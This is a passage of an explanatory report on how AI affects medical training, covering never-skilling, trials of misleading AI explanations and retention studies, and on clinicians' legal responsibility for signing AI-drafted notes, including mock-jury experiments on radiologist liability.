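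Oakley (2026), in *Never-Skilling*, says this practice builds schemas, or mental models that the brain distils from many experiences. A student builds them by making a prediction, finding out what was wrong with it and adjusting. For example, she might see a breathless patient and think of pneumonia and heart failure. When her teacher asks about a blood clot in the lung, she learns that she tends to forget it. If a chatbot had listed all three diagnoses first, she would have had the right list without learning that she tends to forget one of them.

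Ke and colleagues also cite the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners hinders them once they know more. This fits their argument less well, because it could suggest that beginners should have more help from AI than experienced doctors, not less. The argument works only if AI gives beginners the wrong kind of help, such as an answer without the steps that lead to it.

In Cottingham (2026), *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, Nan Liu, whose team wrote the Perspective, describes three ways never-skilling can happen. Students may not learn to reason because AI supplies the answers. They may also not learn when to trust AI and when to check it, or how to monitor their own thinking and recognize when they are unsure.

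Ke and colleagues use the term "false proficiency" for performance that looks competent but lasts only while the trainee is using AI. According to OnlineMedEd, they write that such a trainee "logs the hours but bypasses the mental work those hours are meant to provide".

Vikram Palit, an Australian paediatrician, gives possible examples in The Medical Republic's *The GP AI learning dilemma*. One student named the right diagnosis but had no answer when asked what else it could be. An intern could recite the steps for reading a chest X-ray but couldn't see the patch of diseased lung on the film. These examples illustrate false proficiency well but are poor evidence that AI causes it, because teachers met students like these long before ChatGPT.

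Ke and colleagues don't claim to have direct evidence from medical education, according to Developments Today. In *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, Gustavo Monnerat, a deputy editor at The Lancet, likewise calls never-skilling "a risk model and research agenda, not a proven phenomenon".

### Why never-skilling is hard to detect and reverse

Trainees have no earlier results to compare with, and their daily work may not reveal a lack of skill either. Suppose two residents both get 85% of their diagnoses right with AI, but without it one would get 80% right and the other 55%. A supervisor who only sees them working with AI can't tell which of them is less skilled.

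Residents who never learned a skill may not realize that they lack it, because they have no earlier performance to compare with. Doctors who have lost a skill may notice that a familiar task has become difficult.

The problem would be even harder to notice if it affected a whole year group. Each student would look normal next to the others, and if examiners set the pass mark relative to the group's average, just as many would pass as before.

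Medical schools have an advantage over hospitals here because they already test students without AI. Quinn expects never-skilled students to struggle in practical and licensing exams. But multiple-choice exams list the possible answers, so a student could pass one and still be poor at thinking of diagnoses unaided, which is one of the tasks students are most likely to leave to a chatbot. Practical exams and open questions are more likely to expose this weakness.

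Never-skilling is probably harder to reverse than deskilling because a deskilled doctor has learned the skill before. A never-skilled doctor would have to learn it from the beginning while working full time, without the supervision and protected time that students get. If never-skilling affected a whole generation, fewer senior doctors would be able to teach the skill. These predictions are theoretical, since nobody has yet identified a group of never-skilled doctors and tried to retrain them.

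Relying on AI may also keep senior doctors from learning new skills. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that an experienced clinician may know little about a particular condition. For example, a cardiologist who asks a chatbot about every skin problem may never learn to recognize rashes.

### A trial of misleading explanations

The trial by Teng and colleagues is often cited in this debate, but it tests overreliance among students, not how well they learn. The researchers gave 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing exam to 111 medical students who had finished their basic courses but hadn't begun their main clinical placements.

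The researchers randomly assigned 37 students to each of three groups. One group saw only the questions. The others also saw AI-generated explanations, which were correct for one group and misleading for the other. The misleading explanations were plausible and often used true statements to support a false conclusion. *Study*, an article by AACE Endocrine AI, gives the results in detail:

| | No explanation | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
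|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence, on a 3-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that chose the option the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

In a study by Teng and colleagues, students typically answered about five of 25 questions correctly without AI explanations, six with correct explanations and two with misleading ones. Misleading explanations cut the odds of a right answer by almost two thirds (odds ratio 0.36), while the small gain from correct explanations was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that, for students like these, false AI explanations do more harm than correct ones do good.

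The first half of that conclusion is well supported. Students given misleading explanations chose the answer the explanations promoted on about 64% of all questions (70% of the 91% they got wrong), compared with about 20% for students who saw no explanation. With the most persuasive explanations, 82% of students chose the promoted answer, compared with 18% without an explanation. With the less persuasive ones, the shares were 42% and 23%.

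The other half is much less certain. Students without explanations seem to have been guessing. If each question had five options, random guessing would give 20% right answers and put a quarter of the wrong answers on any particular wrong option, which almost exactly matches their results. The questions were evidently far too hard for them, so correct explanations should have been able to help them a lot.

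Correct explanations barely helped. If students had followed them as readily as they followed the misleading ones, they would have got about 64% of the questions right instead of 23%. It seems unlikely that students are that much more receptive to falsehoods than to the truth. Perhaps the correct explanations described the relevant medicine without pointing clearly to an answer, while the misleading ones each promoted a specific option. If so, the lack of benefit in this trial is weak evidence about correct AI explanations in general.

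Both kinds of explanation made students more confident, even about wrong answers. Students who saw correct explanations were still more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident either way, so they couldn't use their confidence to tell which answers to check.

Teng and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were either entirely right or entirely wrong, while real AI output often mixes the two, so the effect may be smaller in practice. More experienced students may also do better. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which wrong AI answers with explanations made laypeople about 21% less accurate, while physicians' accuracy held steady. The more clinical experience people had, the better they resisted bad advice. The trial in Pakistan showed that experience doesn't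 always protect doctors this well.

Teng and colleagues' trial can't show what the students learned, because the explanations were on the screen during the test. To test for mis-skilling, the researchers would have had to question the students on the same topics weeks later, without AI, and see whether they repeated the false reasoning.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment with 175 university students, whose average age was 18.5. They pretended to be clinicians and judged whether tissue samples showed Lyndsay syndrome, the invented disease that Vinas and colleagues also used. Some heard that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and others nothing about its accuracy. Warning students that the AI could be wrong reduced how much of its bias they picked up. This is encouraging because a warning is easy to give. But the students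 only had to compare the amounts of two colours, and noticing bias in a chatbot's reasoning about a patient is much harder.

### What students say about their own use

Surveys show that many students already use AI in their studies. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* cites an Austrian survey of 438 students in which 80% had used AI for their studies or assignments, and a Nigerian survey in which 44% had used it during clinical training. In another study, 96% of medical students reported that Glass AI, a diagnostic tool, made them more confident in their diagnoses.

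Self-report is a reasonable way to find out how many students use AI, what they use it for and what worries them, but a poor way to find out whether they are losing or failing to build skills, since a student with false proficiency would by definition feel competent. In Teng and colleagues' results, students' confidence also rose when the explanations were wrong, which is why the 96% figure is such weak evidence. Repeating a survey over a year could show changes in students' habits but not in their reasoning.

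*Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of Abdulnour and colleagues' review, mentions research in which people who used AI more often scored lower on critical thinking, especially younger people. This comparison doesn't show whether frequent use weakened their thinking or whether people who found critical thinking difficult turned to AI more often.

### Testing students later, without AI

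The strongest evidence that AI helps students comes from tests they take with the AI available. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial in which students with a language model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than both students without one and the model alone. The second comparison is impressive because doctors with AI often do worse than the AI by itself. But students with false proficiency would also score well while they had the AI, so a test for never-skilling would need to measure how the same students do without it a few months later.

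Tan, Ang and Ibrahim (2026), in *The influence of ChatGPT on medical student learning*, review randomized trials of students who learned with ChatGPT and report gains in clinical reasoning and short-term knowledge. Short-term gains are useful, but students need to remember the material long after a course ends.

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention* (Padmavathi, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) did test students later. Second-year students at a medical college in Tamil Nadu, India, learned about two groups of antibiotics. For aminoglycosides, they heard a 15-minute lecture and then studied from textbooks for an hour. For quinolones, they heard a lecture of the same length and then studied for an hour with ChatGPT, Gemini or NotebookLM. They took supervised written tests with short-answer questions.

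| Average score, out of 30 | Textbooks | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Immediately afterwards | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| One week later | 12.5 | 19.2 |
| One month later | 7.8 | 15.5 |

The topic or the order of the sessions could explain this difference. The same students did both sessions, always with textbooks first, and the sessions covered different topics, so quinolones may just be easier to remember. If AI did cause the difference, it would be strong evidence against the idea that students who learn with AI remember nothing once they no longer have it.

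The order also matters because the AI session began only after students had taken all the tests on aminoglycosides, including the one a month later. By then, they could guess that more tests on quinolones were coming and might have revised for them. A month after the textbook session, students scored barely higher than before it, which suggests that few had revised. The students also learned how to write good prompts before the AI session, but had no equivalent training in how to study before the textbook session. Padmavathi and colleagues accept that their study can't show that AI caused the improvement.

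Roark, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a better design in *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*. They randomly assigned 44 students in South Carolina to two groups. One group prepared for a discussion of Cushing disease with a custom version of ChatGPT and for a discussion of prostate cancer with ordinary resources, and the other did the reverse. Teachers scored the discussions without knowing who had used the AI.

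| | With the AI tutor | With ordinary resources |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation form, out of 12 | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| Group discussion, out of 16 | 14.9 | 13.7 |
| Quiz 2–4 days later, out of 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| End-of-block exam, out of 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The differences in the preparation forms and discussions were statistically significant, but those in the quiz and exam were not. The exam result was close to significant (P = 0.052). Each case had only two exam questions, and most students got the same score under both conditions, so the exam could have detected only a large difference. Everyone had also taken part in the discussions before the exam, which gave students who had prepared less well a chance to catch up.

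Of the 44 students, 34 said the AI tutor had made their reasoning clearer, although they did no better in the quiz. The tutor also gave them a structure that the other students lacked, so a good worksheet with the same questions might have worked just as well.

A few trials have run for longer. *Enhancing self-directed learning with custom GPT AI facilitation among medical students* (2024) describes a trial in which 103 students had 12 weeks of problem-based training, with or without an AI tool, and were followed until week 14. The outcomes included a general test of critical thinking and a scale of self-directed learning, neither of which directly measures whether a student can diagnose a patient.

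Results in dentistry suggest that students can perform better with AI without learning more. Quinn cites a systematic review of dental students who used AI to find tooth decay on X-rays. In some studies the students detected more decay with AI, but the reviewers found little evidence of lasting learning.

A proper test of never-skilling would randomly assign students to different rules for using AI over at least a year, then test them all without it on cases they had never seen. Students would have to ask for information and suggest diagnoses themselves instead of choosing from a list. Researchers would need about 250 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. Keeping a comparison group away from AI for a year would be hard because most students already use it. Comparing free use with use only after the student's own attempt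 would be more realistic, and probably more useful to medical schools.

### How supervisors can question the use of AI

Abdulnour and colleagues propose a method called DEFT-AI for supervisors to use when a trainee has consulted AI. *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of teaching slides, gives the full name as diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation. A supervisor might use it with a resident who has asked a chatbot about a woman with chest pain and now thinks the patient has a blood clot in her lung.

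| Step | What the supervisor might do |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Ask how the resident reached this diagnosis, what they typed into the chatbot and whether its answer added to their own list or replaced it |
| Evidence | Ask what supports a clot, what counts against it and whether the resident opened the sources the chatbot cited |
| Feedback | Ask the resident what they missed, where they disagreed with the chatbot and who was right |
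| Teaching | Explain how to estimate the risk of a clot, and how a vague or leading prompt can produce a misleading answer |
| AI recommendation | Agree when and how the resident should use AI for similar cases |

The first two steps detect false proficiency best, because a resident who has only read the chatbot's answer will struggle to defend it. The supervisor can also ask the resident to present the next case without AI.

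For the last step, Abdulnour and colleagues distinguish two ways of working with AI. A "centaur" gives some tasks to the AI but keeps the important decisions. A "cyborg" works with the AI throughout and keeps refining its output. They recommend that trainees work like centaurs when the stakes are high or the answer is uncertain, and like cyborgs on well-defined, low-risk tasks.

DEFT-AI is cheap and builds on a kind of questioning that many doctors already use. But it takes time that supervisors may not have, and it works only if the trainee admits to using AI. No trial appears to have tested whether residents taught this way reason better when they work without AI.

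### Practice with right and wrong answers

Ke and colleagues recommend three phases of training, which Quinn adapts for dentistry. Students first show that they can reason without AI. They then practise finding errors in AI output and compare their own performance with and without it. They use AI with patients only after these two phases, and under supervision.

The error-finding exercises need to include both right and wrong AI answers, and teachers should score how often students accept the right ones as well as how often they catch the wrong ones. The Chinese trainees in general practice would score badly on such a test, because they accepted most of GPT-4o's faulty responses as well as the sound ones. Good training would make them reject more of the faulty responses only, whereas training that just made them suspicious would make them reject more of both.

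*From authoring to editing* proposes similar exercises for AI draft notes. After a simulated consultation with an ambient scribe running, students check the draft for factual errors, missing content, hallucinations and statements attributed to the wrong person. They have some basis for judging the draft because they were in the room.

Teachers have begun to try shorter versions. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which residents ask an AI a clinical question, check whether its answer makes sense, compare it with outside sources and decide whether it applies to the patient. They also learn to check more carefully when a mistake would be more dangerous. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on AI's limitations and then did diagnostic exercises with a chatbot.

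Such sessions can teach students how to check AI, but half an hour probably won't change their habits much. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice. Students may also need to know more medicine before these exercises can help, because spotting a wrong dose requires knowing or looking up the right one.

### Attempting the case before asking AI

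A simpler rule requires students to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Tony Girgis, a GP quoted by The Medical Republic, compares this with learning to read electrocardiograms. The machine prints its own interpretation, but teachers folded that part of the paper over until students had given theirs. Girgis calls this sequence "the whole answer to never-skilling" but says it takes discipline.

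Having students answer before they see the AI's answer is a good way to address much of the problem of overreliance and skill loss. Students still get the practice, they find out what they missed, and the AI can't anchor their first impression. Teachers also get a record of each student's own thinking, which they can follow over time. However, a tired student may type anything to get to the AI's answer, so the first attempt should count towards the grade.

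In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents assessed mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. The added confidence could be useful if they were right to begin with, but it could also make them surer of their mistakes. Some of it may come from looking at the image again, since no residents did a second reading without AI.

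*Flight rules for clinical AI* goes further and suggests restricting trainees' access to AI in clinical care until they have basic competence. A hospital could enforce this in its own software, but it can't easily stop a student from using AI on a phone. Requiring students to attempt a problem before they use AI is easier to build into coursework.

### Tutors that ask questions

AI can also give students more of the effortful practice that never-skilling would deprive them of. Monnerat distinguishes systems that deliver answers from those that ask questions and give feedback. The tutor in Roark and colleagues' trial asked questions. It took students through a case in stages and asked them to explain and justify their reasoning at each one. Teachers helped write its instructions so that it matched the course's goals.

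This is the best tested of the four methods, although the evidence is still limited. Students who used the tutor did better in discussions, and there was no sign that they remembered less. The trial can't show whether the questioning was responsible, because it didn't compare the tutor with a chatbot that simply answered students' questions. That comparison would be easy to run by giving the same model different instructions.

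Laurah Turner, who leads work on AI at the University of Cincinnati's medical college, took a similar approach when students began using ChatGPT to write their reflective assignments. She adapted an AI coach to guide them through reflection instead of banning AI. Her college uses AI exercises from the first year onwards, whereas Liu's team wants students to demonstrate independent reasoning before they use AI as a clinical tool. The two positions are compatible if first-year students use AI to practise reasoning rather than having it reason for them. But a student who tires of the tutor's questions can open an ordinary chatbot and ask for the answer.

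### The case for learning with AI

Liu accepts that AI could show students far more cases than any single hospital and give them instant feedback suited to their level. A student on a short placement may never see a rare disease, but could work through 20 simulated patients who have it. Andy Qiao, a medical student in New York, told Cottingham that practising psychiatric interviews with AI made him less anxious about talking to real patients. Keeping AI away from students also has a drawback, because they will need to use it well once they qualify.

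According to OnlineMedEd, a historical analysis in NEJM AI found that the stethoscope, the calculator and the electronic health record all raised fears that doctors would lose skills. Doctors adopted the calculator without any obvious disaster. Few people would now argue that they should work out doses by hand to keep in practice, and a calculator probably prevents more errors than it causes.

The comparison with calculators is a good reason not to panic, but it has limits. A calculator gives the right answer, so doctors don't need to be good at arithmetic to check it, whereas a language model can be wrong in ways that only someone who knows the subject will notice. Children also usually learn what multiplication means before they rely on calculators, much the same order that Ke and colleagues recommend for AI. Finally, doctors who use a calculator still have to decide which sum to do, but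 a chatbot can make that decision too.

Some skills may soon not be worth teaching. The Medical Republic reports the argument that nobody needs to navigate by the stars now that GPS exists, and Grover, in *Neverskilling*, treats it as certain that some learners will never build particular abilities. This raises the question of which skills medicine can do without. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* lists documentation, billing and scheduling as work that AI can help automate. Students who never learn billing codes would lose little and have more time to see patients.

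Diagnosis is a harder case because AI is becoming good at it. In one study described by The Medical Republic, Google's AMIE system carried out 300 video consultations with actors playing patients, and assessors rated it on par with practising GPs at taking histories, diagnosing and managing patients. If systems like this become reliable enough, students may have less need for some of the reasoning they now spend years learning.

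Such a system might still leave the doctor to judge whether any of its suggestions suits the patient. Palit gives the example of a child with kidney problems who needed the antibiotic vancomycin. An AI tool suggested three ways to dose the drug, each reasonable for some patients. A junior doctor might have tried to choose the best of the three, but Palit knew that this child's case was too complicated for any of them and that the right step was to call the infectious disease team.

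## What a clinician's signature on an AI draft guarantees

A doctor who signs an AI draft takes responsibility for it, even if they lack the skill or time to check it. How much this protects patients depends on what the rules require of a signature, what the doctor asserts by signing, and what the signature proves afterwards.

Suppose the note for the woman with dizziness says she takes her blood pressure tablet every day, when she stopped two weeks ago. The doctor's electronic signature, with a date and time, meets the formal requirements. By signing, the doctor asserts that the note is accurate, even though it is wrong. The signature proves only that someone using the doctor's login approved this text at that time, not that the doctor read it.

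### American rules on signing the record

Hospitals that treat patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, must meet standards called the conditions of participation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), the person responsible for providing or evaluating a service must authenticate the record entry about it, in writing or electronically. The entry must also be legible, complete, dated and timed, and hospitals must keep accurately written records. A note with a false statement or an important gap can therefore break the rules even if it is properly signed. But the regulation doesn't require evidence that the signer read the entry.

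According to guidance from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, Medicare's conditions of participation don't prohibit doctors from signing with a rubber stamp. Medicare's payment policy does prohibit stamps, so a hospital whose doctors used them could pass an inspection and still have its claims refused.

In a passage about human scribes, Medicare's manual for claim reviewers treats the physician's signature as affirming that the note adequately documents the care. Reviewers only have to look for the signature and date, not for proof that the physician read the note.

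The person who signs an order, such as a prescription or a scan, may not be the person who gave it. Noridian, a company that processes Medicare claims, states on its page *Order Authentication Requirements* (2018) that another practitioner responsible for the patient's care can authenticate an order if state law and hospital policy allow it. The signature then shows that this practitioner has accepted responsibility for the order, but they may not know first-hand why their colleague gave it.

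The rule closest to a reading requirement covers machine printouts. If an electrocardiogram shows when the machine made the recording but not when the practitioner reviewed it, the practitioner must sign, date and time the printout or mention the review elsewhere in the record. Hospitals could ask for something similar with AI drafts, which would give them a dated statement that the doctor reviewed the draft, but a busy doctor could make that statement as automatically as signing.

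CMS expects hospitals to show how their systems prevent anyone from altering an entry after authentication. If the system works, an electronic signature proves that the text in the record is what the doctor approved and that nobody changed it later, for example after a patient complained.

### Professional standards

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license American doctors. In April 2024, it published a policy that makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm, as Ashoo reports. The federation accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still expects them to interpret the output and justify their decisions. The policy is a recommendation to the boards, not a law, but the boards can discipline doctors or take away their licences.

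British doctors have similar obligations. The General Medical Council, which regulates them, requires records to be clear, accurate, contemporaneous and legible, however the doctor produces them. NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes expects clinicians to review a draft, and revise it if necessary, before acting on it. A doctor who approves drafts without reading them is ignoring that guidance even if every note is correct, although the lapse is then unlikely to be noticed.

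### Two laws written with AI in mind

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling overseers to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, and to disregard or override that output. Many AI medical devices count as high-risk, but an AI scribe that only writes up a conversation may not.

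The Act's requirements were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. Under either timetable, companies that make such devices don't have to comply yet. It is also unclear how much awareness will help, since even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial did much worse when the advice was wrong.

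California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, attaches a legal consequence to review. Clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

Under this law, a clinic can leave out the AI disclaimer only if a clinician reads the draft. This exemption makes most sense if review catches most errors, but physicians in the simulated inbox missed about two thirds of them. The exemption also removes a possible extra check, because a patient who knew that AI had drafted a reply might question strange advice. However, patients would probably stop noticing a disclaimer that appeared on every message.

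### Negligence and the standard of care

The signature matters most when a patient is harmed and sues. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026) points out that a clinical note is a legal document and evidence in a malpractice claim as well as an aid to care.

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and harmed them as a result. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. American courts usually rely on expert witnesses to establish it. English courts use the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the doctor's conduct as proper. Judges can still reject an accepted practice if it has no logical basis.

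The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has published a statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI. A commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), concludes that the Bolam test still applies to clinical negligence.

If most doctors came to skim their AI drafts, a doctor who missed an error by skimming could argue in defence that most colleagues do the same. That defence would probably be weak for a short visit note, because there is no good reason to sign one without reading it. It would be stronger for a summary of a 400-page chart, because doctors can't realistically check the summary against the whole chart.

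When AI gives advice, doctors face a further problem. A patient can blame them for following wrong advice, but also for rejecting right advice.

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor followed it | The patient benefits | A patient who is harmed can ask why the doctor didn't check |
| The doctor rejected it | A patient who is harmed can ask why the doctor ignored the AI | The patient benefits, and probably nobody hears about it |

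Only two of these four outcomes lead to lawsuits. A radiologist may have correctly overruled the AI 50 times, but the case that reaches court will be the one in which the radiologist was wrong to overrule it.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that a doctor isn't automatically negligent for failing to defer to an AI, even one that is more accurate than doctors. Negligence depends on what it was reasonable for a human being to understand and act on in that situation, which an average accuracy rate can't settle. Berz would base legal responsibility on whether institutions have validated the AI and whether its output can be explained. This seems a sound account of what negligence law is for, but a jury might not reason the same way.

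### What mock juries decided

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues have tested this in a series of experiments. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and another had missed a lung cancer in a patient who later died.

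The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI. In the others, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes. These are the results available for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
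| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but about 17 more jurors in every 100 sided against the radiologist when an AI had spotted the bleed than when there was no AI. With more than 1,300 participants in total, chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 6 fewer jurors in every 100 sided against the radiologist than when there was no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

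Radiologists faced a version of this problem long before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, a radiologist, on how hard it is to persuade jurors that missing an abnormality was excusable once someone has pointed it out and they can see it themselves. An AI's mark on the scan may worsen this hindsight bias, because it shows jurors both where to look and that the abnormality was detected at the time.

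Telling participants the AI's error rates made them more lenient toward the radiologist. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. This fits the cases in which the AI disagreed with the radiologist, but it doesn't obviously explain why support for the patient fell from 50% to a third when the AI had also missed the bleed. In that version, participants learned the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. If the stated rate was low, they may have concluded that this bleed was unusually hard to see.

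### An incentive to agree with the AI

The experiment didn't include a radiologist who followed a false alarm. In the closest version, the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, and half the jurors sided against the radiologist. Nearly three quarters did so when the radiologist rejected correct advice. On these figures, a radiologist who expects to make some mistakes is legally safer making the same ones as the AI.

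Acting on a false alarm from the AI is even safer for the radiologist, because it usually leads to an unnecessary scan rather than a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, and everyone shares the expense.

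Liability could therefore encourage overreliance, which the doctor's review is supposed to prevent. There is some evidence that radiologists feel this pressure. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists (32%) were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI, and 20 said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. Only four said they looked less carefully at a scan after the AI had labelled it negative, but people are poor judges of their own vigilance, and the survey didn't measure their behaviour.

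### Reading the scan twice

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment that suggests a partial solution. Bernstein's team gave 282 people one of two versions of the same brain bleed case. In one, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist then read it once. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. In both versions, the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed.

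Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, while 53% thought so of the radiologist who read it twice. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 33 points. The 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when there was no AI, so the second reading may have removed most of the penalty for contradicting the AI. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different participants and may have asked slightly different questions.

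In the version where the radiologist read the scan twice, the radiologist put in more effort and also formed an independent opinion before seeing the AI's output. Jurors may have favored the radiologist for either reason. The difference matters because a hospital could have doctors record their opinion before seeing the AI's output without requiring two full readings.

The experiment shows that people forgive a mistake more readily when the doctor followed a careful procedure. It does not show that reading twice catches more bleeds, since the second reading changed nothing for this patient. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes the choice as a trade-off between reading time and legal risk that each practice has to weigh for itself.

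All of these participants judged a written summary on their own. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and argue with each other, and either could weaken or strengthen the effect of the AI's finding. Most malpractice cases settle without reaching a jury, but lawyers settle partly based on what they think a jury would do, so jurors' attitudes can affect these cases too.

Nobody seems to have run the same kind of experiment with an AI draft note. Jurors might judge a doctor more harshly for missing an error in a note than for missing a finding on a scan, because seeing a small bleed on a CT scan takes training, while anyone can read a false statement that the patient takes her tablets every day and wonder how the doctor missed it.

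### Who has been liable so far

There are few precedents. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The software's developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Vendors of AI scribes and chatbots have reason to use similar wording, and a doctor's signature on the draft makes it easier for them to argue that the decision was the doctor's.

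Other courts may be less favorable to developers. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. But he was talking about AI in general, and in most industries no licensed professional signs off on each output.

In Britain, negligence claims that name AI as a possible factor have only begun to appear. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warned in June 2026 that patients could sue clinicians over AI errors and that courts could hold the clinicians "wholly liable". In one of its examples, which Patient Safety Learning (2026) repeats from the Guardian, an AI wrongly recommends a higher dose of warfarin, and the patient then needs surgery and intensive care for severe bleeding. In *AI in the NHS*, the law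 firm JMW reports the society's fear that doctors will become a "liability sink" for technology's mistakes, and accepts that the law in England and Wales generally places clinical responsibility on the treating clinician.

The society represents doctors, so it has an interest in the answer, and the warning needs some qualification. According to Clyde & Co's commentary, NHS trusts have a non-delegable duty of care when they use AI, which means a trust can't escape its duty to patients by handing part of the work to a contractor or a software company. The NHS normally pays the damages when its hospital staff are negligent. A hospital doctor is therefore unlikely to pay for an AI's mistake personally, but could still face a disciplinary investigation and the strain of being named in a claim.

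The government has not settled the question. The health department said it would review the society's recommendations, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*, and NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, is drafting guidance.

### The case for holding the signer responsible

The simplest argument for the present system is that the doctor is often the only person who can catch the error. The woman told her doctor she had stopped taking the tablet. The vendor wasn't in the room, and the hospital's managers will never read the note. If the doctor weren't responsible for the note, an error that would take seconds to correct could stay in her record for years.

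Asking doctors to check their visit notes is also reasonable. If each note takes about 42 seconds to read, like the typical one in Melbourne, a doctor who sees 25 patients a day could read all the notes in less than 18 minutes, which is probably less time than the scribe saves. Correcting the notes would take longer, but lack of time is a weak excuse for not reading them.

A signature also gives the patient someone to hold to account. Sánchez writes that an identified, licensed clinician is accountable for unassisted reasoning, whereas accountability for AI support is spread across developers, hospitals and users. Patients could lose out if each of these parties could plausibly blame the others.

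Doctors seem to think about liability. In a survey by Blease and colleagues, half of the 141 British GPs with scribes were "slightly concerned" about the medicolegal risk. Slight concern may lead a doctor to glance over a note, but it isn't evidence that the threat of a lawsuit makes anyone read more carefully.

There is good reason to doubt that legal liability makes doctors check AI drafts carefully before signing them. To use invented numbers, suppose a doctor signs 5,500 notes a year, a careful check takes 90 seconds, and one unread note in 100,000 leads to a claim. A doctor who never checked would face a claim about once every 18 years, and preventing that claim would take about 2,500 hours of checking. The checks would prevent other harm too, so they may well be worth the time, but the doctor would almost never see a legal consequence of skipping one. Most people find it hard to stay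 careful for that long when nothing seems to go wrong.

### The case that the signature mainly moves the blame

The argument for holding the doctor responsible is much weaker when the doctor can't realistically check the output. Ashoo divides checking an AI's medical answer into three tasks: confirming that the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, that the AI has interpreted them properly, and that its conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. The first is straightforward, but an answer whose citations are all correct can still reach the wrong conclusion. The second takes time and a good understanding of the research, and few doctors have time for the third.

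Sometimes the doctor can't check the AI's output. The American Medical Association gives the example of an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor may have no way to verify what went into it. Hospitals can also require a particular tool, which leaves doctors responsible for the output of software they didn't choose and may not be able to turn off.

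People outside medicine seem inclined to blame the doctor anyway. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim wrote that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the operator as controlling the technology. They noted that physicians were judged more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators.

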